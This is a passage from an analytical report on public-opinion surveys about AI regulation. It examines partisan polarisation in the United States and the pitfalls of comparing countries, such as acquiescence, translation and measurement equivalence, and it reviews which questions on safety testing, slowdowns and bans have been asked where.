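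An experiment can measure a political leader's effect more directly. When Verasight asked about transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, naming Bernie Sanders lowered support by 5 points. With about 845 people in each group, the drop is barely larger than chance would produce. Sanders' name could also have attracted some Democrats and put off more Republicans, which the average would not show. The effect may not carry over to safety tests, which are very different from taking half of a company's stock.

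*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which Americans were told about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates, to test whether people excuse such behavior in their own party. Among 1,477 participants who liked the Republican Party much more than the Democrats, 41% wanted to pause the development and use of powerful AI. That is a large minority for such a drastic measure, but the experiment did not vary which policy their party supported.

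Trade offers clearer evidence because Trump changed his own party's position on it. In two experiments, Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied which parties supported a hypothetical American free trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. If opinion on AI works the same way, Republicans could turn against a testing law because Democrats proposed it, even before Republican leaders took a position. The effect might be smaller for AI if people care more about losing control of it than about the terms of a trade agreement.

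Politicians have been more divided than voters for some time. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 were significantly less supportive than Democrats of government regulation of AI, including rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, found broad support from both parties among state legislators at about the same time. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted replied, so those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Both results could be right, since Republicans can be less supportive than Democrats without being opposed.

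Jacobson and colleagues also studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They argue that the parties could cooperate because neither was yet identified with the issue and legislators listened to academics whom both sides considered neutral. They identify four things that can trigger a partisan dispute: how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who campaigns for them, and which existing policy area the issue becomes part of. For example, a testing law may appeal more to Republicans if it is presented as protection against foreign hackers than as a new federal agency's power over business. Agreement also became harder as legislators moved from mild to stronger measures, which suggests that a power to block a release would divide the parties more than a duty to publish test results.

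Voters do not yet clearly associate AI regulation with one party. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that slightly more voters trusted the Republicans on the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI. This could protect the current agreement, because many people have no trusted party to follow. It could also mean that the strongest party cues are still to come.

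In the United States, partisan opinion on AI has already reversed once. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Democrats were more supportive of AI development than Republicans. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks American opinion daily, found that Republican support had overtaken Democratic support by December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The paper suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party is in charge. Its data cannot rule out other causes, such as the growing ties between Trump and technology executives.

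A party dispute could make a testing law much harder to pass even if most people still supported it. Republicans made up about a third of the AI Policy Institute's sample. If their support for mandatory pre-release testing fell from 72% to 52% and nobody else changed their mind, national support would fall only from 71% to about 64%. But with only about half of Republicans in favor, Republican members of Congress would have much less reason to vote for the law.

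## How far surveys from different countries can be compared

If 70% of people in each of two countries tell a pollster that AI needs rules, the two publics may still hold different views. They may have different technologies in mind, and people in one country may be more inclined to agree with any statement in a survey.

### What people take "AI" to mean

Before adding questions about AI to its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, Gallup tested drafts in 48 cognitive interviews. In these interviews, participants answer a question and then explain how they understood it and reached their answer. Local interviewers spoke to users and nonusers of AI in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in November and December 2025. Lau and Nugroho describe the results in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*.

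When asked what AI meant to them, participants mostly talked about chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use to make predictions. Some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". An answer about regulating AI may therefore be about regulating chatbots, and someone who wants chatbots to stop giving false information may have no view on software that ranks job applicants.

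Gallup tried defining AI as something that lets devices do what usually requires human thinking, but participants found this more confusing than useful. The final questionnaire instead lists common uses, such as writing text, creating images and answering questions, and names tools familiar in each country. This is easier to understand, but it ties the answers to generative AI. People may also be judging the particular products named, which differ between countries.

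Pew Research Center (2025) described AI more abstractly in its 25-country survey, as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", and gave recognizing speech or pictures as examples. Pew's respondents may have thought of unlocking a phone with face recognition, while Gallup's will mostly have thought of a chatbot. Neither description would lead many people to think about whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

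Many participants also refused to choose between hope and worry about AI. One South African proudly called ChatGPT his company's 15th employee, but he worried about jobs in his country and feared that AI would kill people. A British participant worried less about themselves than about people starting their careers. If many people have such mixed feelings, an either/or question can make two similar countries look opposed, because a slight difference in mood decides which answer people give. The World Poll therefore asks separate yes/no questions about each feeling.

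Gallup and Pew each published results from 37 countries in September 2026, five days apart, with very different headlines. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports for Gallup that optimism outweighs concern. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports for Pew that people are pessimistic about jobs and economic inequality. Both can be right, since a person can enjoy using AI and still expect it to put others out of work. Gallup's own results support this explanation. According to Chalfant, majorities in 25 countries expected AI to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to be good for their country.

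### Agreeing with everything

Acquiescence can put countries in the wrong order. Suppose a pollster asks people in two invented countries whether they agree that AI needs strict rules, and later whether they agree that AI should be free of them.

| Country | AI needs strict rules | AI should be free of strict rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% agree | 55% agree | 30 points |
| B | 70% agree | 20% agree | 50 points |

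If the pollster publishes only the first result, A appears to support strict rules more than B does. But A's two figures add up to 140%, so at least 40% of people there agreed with two statements that contradict each other. Measured by the difference between the two figures, support is stronger in B, at 50 points compared with 30 in A.

Even the difference can mislead. Suppose 40% of people in A agreed with both statements and nobody in B did. Among people who agreed with only one statement, 75% in A (45 out of 60) and 78% in B (70 out of 90) wanted strict rules. On this measure the two countries are almost the same, and A's apparent lead came from people who would have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

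Polls on AI rules rarely include both statements, so readers usually can't make this correction. The nine-country survey on military AI has a similar pair, although it concerns war. Jungherr and colleagues asked people how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that a country should do everything in its power, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states, and that military force is never justified. Taiwanese respondents averaged 5.31 on the first statement and 5.48 on the second, while Americans averaged 5.01 and 3.70. Some Taiwanese may see self-defense as an exception to the second statement, but many may simply have been inclined to agree with statements in general.

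A trade-off question avoids this problem because nobody can choose both sides, but the answers can be compared across countries only if respondents in every country read the same descriptions of each side.

### Translating "regulation", "safety" and "oversight"

Translators often have no exact equivalent for key words such as "regulation" and "safety". In French, *réglementation* suggests written rules, while *régulation* can also mean steering a whole sector. The usual Chinese word for regulation, *jianguan*, combines supervising with managing, so respondents may think of officials watching companies as much as of laws. The usual words for "safety" in Chinese, Hindi and German also mean "security".

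In the military AI survey, terms about control and oversight changed meaning in translation. The English questionnaire asked whether "unchecked" AI development could threaten humanity's existence. The Finnish version used *valvomaton*, which means unsupervised, and the Spanish version used *descontrolado*, which means out of control. Respondents who agreed may therefore have had different concerns in mind, such as a lack of checks on AI companies in Finland and AI that nobody can stop in Spain.

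The effect on the averages was probably small here. The Finnish average was 5.54, the American 5.59 and the Spanish 5.40. Italians read almost the same word as Spaniards but averaged only 4.85, so something other than this word must account for most of that gap.

The labels on the answer scale also differed, which affects the comparison between China and Taiwan. Taiwan's scale ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", while the Chinese labels are closer to "strongly oppose" and "strongly endorse". A Chinese respondent who feared losing control to AI might have chosen "strongly oppose" to express dislike of the prospect, which would have counted as disagreement that the risk exists.

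Most people in China probably understood the labels as intended. But this kind of misunderstanding would lower China's scores on AI's risks and raise its scores on AI's benefits, and China did score lower than Taiwan on risks and higher on benefits. Answers about losing control also varied more in China (a standard deviation of 1.72, against 1.30 in Taiwan), which would be expected if some people had read the scale differently. Real differences of opinion could produce the same pattern, so the gap between China and Taiwan is less certain than it looks.

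Researchers often check a translation by having a second translator translate it back and comparing the result with the original. This catches wrong words, but it can't show whether correctly translated words have the same associations in both languages. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, used this method for a Japanese version of a set of questions on attitudes to AI, and experts reviewed the result. But when 3,689 people in Japan answered the questions, one item was so weakly related to the others that the researchers dropped it.

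### Testing whether questions work alike

A set of questions has measurement equivalence if people with the same attitude give the same answers, on average, whichever country they live in. Researchers test this with several questions about one attitude. A simple model of each answer is

answer = *a* + *b* × attitude + chance

Here *b* measures how strongly the answer depends on the attitude, and *a* is the answer's starting level. If *b* is the same in every country, researchers can compare relationships, such as whether people who like AI are more willing to see armies use it. To compare national averages, *a* must also be the same. If people in one country rate a particular use of AI half a point higher than equally enthusiastic people elsewhere, *a* is higher there for that question.

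Researchers first fit the model separately in each country. They then require *b* to be the same in every country, then *a* as well, and check how much worse the model fits after each step. A common measure of fit has a maximum of 1, and by convention a drop of more than 0.010 is a warning that the questions work differently from country to country.

Jungherr and colleagues ran this test on their six questions about military uses of AI. When they treated the six as measures of one attitude, forcing *b* to be equal lowered the fit by only 0.002, but forcing *a* to be equal lowered it by 0.015, so the national averages were not strictly comparable. When they separated lethal from non-lethal uses, forcing *a* to be equal lowered the fit by 0.009, just inside the limit. They therefore treat national averages as approximate and rely mainly on relationships within countries.

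A set of questions can pass this test and still suffer from acquiescence, a general habit of agreeing. If people in one country rate all six uses a little higher out of habit, the model will register the increase as a more favorable attitude, because nothing in the data separates the two. The test detects only questions that behave differently from the rest. To detect acquiescence, researchers need statements worded in opposite directions.

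Researchers rarely test whether questions about general attitudes to AI measure the same thing in different countries. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, tested a Chinese set of questions on 920 undergraduates, but they compared men with women and academic disciplines with each other, not countries. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports more positive attitudes to AI in Germany than in Serbia, with the caution that the study did not assess whether its questions were equivalent in the two countries.

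*Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in 24 countries, includes other checks. Using only the 170 of its 192 measures that had enough answers in every country hardly changed its statistical results. Using only the 16 countries where interviews began in 2024 changed them more, and about 13% of the estimated relationships switched between positive and negative. *Conditional Values* acknowledges that these checks do not establish that the questions work the same way in every language.

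Surveys on older topics have often failed tests of whether their results can be compared across countries. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) notes that a well-known set of questions about liberal democracy did not meet the standard for comparing averages across sixty countries. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) re-examined an international survey of trust in scientists and found, in one analysis, that a question about whether scientists are qualified worked differently in Italy and Taiwan than elsewhere.

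*The Water Insecurity Experiences (WISE) Scales are suitable for use* reports that a set of questions about water problems met or nearly met this standard in the United States, Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil and Uganda. But people can remember whether they had enough water, whereas a question about regulating AI requires them to judge something they may never have considered.

Many headline results on AI rules come from a single question, such as whether AI requires regulation. Researchers can't run this test on one question, so they don't know whether those results are comparable. A pollster could find out by asking several questions about oversight in each country, including some worded against oversight.

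### Interviewers and screens

Survey methods often differ between rich and poor countries, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the method from real differences in opinion. Poushter and colleagues interviewed people face to face in ten countries, all of them middle-income except Israel, while most of the countries they surveyed by telephone are wealthy. Kenyans were interviewed in person and Germans by telephone, so a difference between their answers may partly reflect the interview method.

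Using the same method in every country does not make the samples fully comparable. For Google's 2024 survey, Ipsos (2025) interviewed people online in every country, but an online sample leaves out far more of the population in Nigeria than in Japan. Comparing only countries with similar internet access, or only those where Pew interviewed people by phone, removes some of this difference.

### People with no prior opinion

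Many survey respondents have no firm opinion about AI. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports that between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. In Pew's survey, 49% of Kenyans had heard nothing about AI. Fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little, yet 89% trusted their country to regulate it effectively. If both Indian figures cover the whole sample, at least 39% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively without reporting that they had heard anything about it.

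Including or excluding undecided people can change how countries compare. In the military AI survey, 28.5% of French respondents but only 6.6% of Chinese respondents felt unable to assess any of the military uses. If 60% of the remaining respondents in each country approved of a particular use, they would make up 43% of the full French sample and 56% of the full Chinese sample.

Undecided people also differ from those who give an opinion. Jungherr and colleagues found that older people, women, people with less education and people who saw fewer benefits in AI were more likely to give no opinion on any of the military uses. Leaving out undecided people would therefore make the public look keener on AI, more so in France than in China.

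Gallup first asks whether people have heard of AI and skips the later questions if they have not. This avoids recording guesses, but the remaining respondents make up nearly the whole population in some countries and a much smaller share in others. People who have heard of AI but don't use it still answer the later questions. In the test interviews, many of them gave thoughtful answers, and one Indian nonuser explained that AI tools improve with more training data. The interviews had only 48 participants, too few to establish how common such understanding is, and Lau and Nugroho say Gallup will keep checking.

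### Comparisons that hold up

Comparing two questions within one country avoids most of these problems, because the same people answer both in the same language. If people tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes, both figures rise, and the effect mostly cancels out when they are compared. In ControlAI's poll, proof of safety was 27 points more popular than a ban on smarter-than-human AI, and British habits in answering surveys can't explain that gap.

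Comparing graduates with school-leavers in one country only requires a question to work similarly for two groups who read the same questionnaire. Researchers can then compare the gap between those groups across countries. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* makes a similar case for comparing gaps between groups.

A country's ranking can depend heavily on how a survey measures opinion. Of the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg studied, China had the highest average agreement that AI requires regulation, but the weakest preference for safety over innovation when people chose between proposals. These choices are the safer basis for comparing countries because they are less affected by people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given.

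Large gaps within one survey are also fairly reliable. For example, a habit of giving high ratings probably can't explain most of the 55-point gap between China and the United States in Edelman's poll on trust in AI. Smaller gaps are much less reliable. Support for an independent authority was 70% in Finland and 64% in the United States, and a slightly stronger habit of agreeing in Finland could produce that difference. No fixed threshold separates reliable gaps from unreliable ones, but a 15-point lead disappeared in the invented example above.

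Asking the same question repeatedly lets researchers compare each country with itself. If Italians always agree more readily than Finns, that habit affects both rounds of a survey and does not distort the change between them. It is therefore safer to compare how much nervousness about AI rose in Italy and Japan than to compare how nervous the two countries are. This works only if the pollster keeps the method and the translation the same, which Ipsos did not do in India.

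A ranking put together from different polls has none of these advantages.

### Where pollsters have asked the same question

Pollsters have compared how people in different countries feel about AI far more often than which safety practices they want. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, an online collection that seems to date from about August 2025, groups similar questions. It has 161 questions on feelings about AI, from 37 countries, but only four on mandatory safety testing, from two countries, and five on banning superintelligence, all from one country.

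The table includes later surveys. "Same question" means one survey used identical wording, apart from translation, in several countries. "Separate questions" means each country's polls used their own wording, and a dash means there is no known question.

| Countries | Safety testing | Independent authority | Slowdown | Ban on smarter-than-human AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain | Same question | Same question | Same question | Separate questions |
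| Germany, France | – | Same question | Same question | – |
| Spain, Canada | – | Same question (KPMG only) | Same question | – |
| Italy, Poland, South Korea, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden | – | Same question | – | – |
| China, India, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa | – | Same question (KPMG only) | – | – |
| Indonesia, Kenya | – | – | – | – |

The only question on testing asked in more than one country is the British government's from 2023, which did not specify that the tests would take place before release. American polls have more precise wording that pollsters elsewhere could borrow. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, for example, almost three-quarters of respondents wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. The closest result for Brazil and South Africa is AlgoSoc's finding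 that people want the government to decide when AI is safe, but it does not mention tests.

Survey questions about independent authorities cover the most countries. The survey that Sacchi and Buzzelli describe asked about an independent authority in 11 countries, and KPMG asked about an independent regulator in 47, though KPMG's respondents could support every kind of regulator at once.

Politico recently polled people in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France on whether AI development should slow down. According to *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, a report by the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, between 45.1% and 50.8% of respondents, depending on the country, thought AI development had gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks. Between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted more powerful models for the benefits they could bring.

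These figures measure support for slowing AI more directly than YouGov's question about regulation. They are much lower than the majorities YouGov found, probably in part because the alternative in Politico's question included a promise of benefits. The six countries' results are so close that the poll is better evidence of their similarity than of any ranking.

The surveys share no question about bans. Americans and Britons answered questions with different definitions and conditions, so the results can't show which public is keener on a ban. The German and American polls on pauses have the same problem.

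The most important comparison missing from the table is between the United States and China, whose companies develop most frontier models. No known survey has asked the general public in both countries the same question about testing, a slowdown or a ban.
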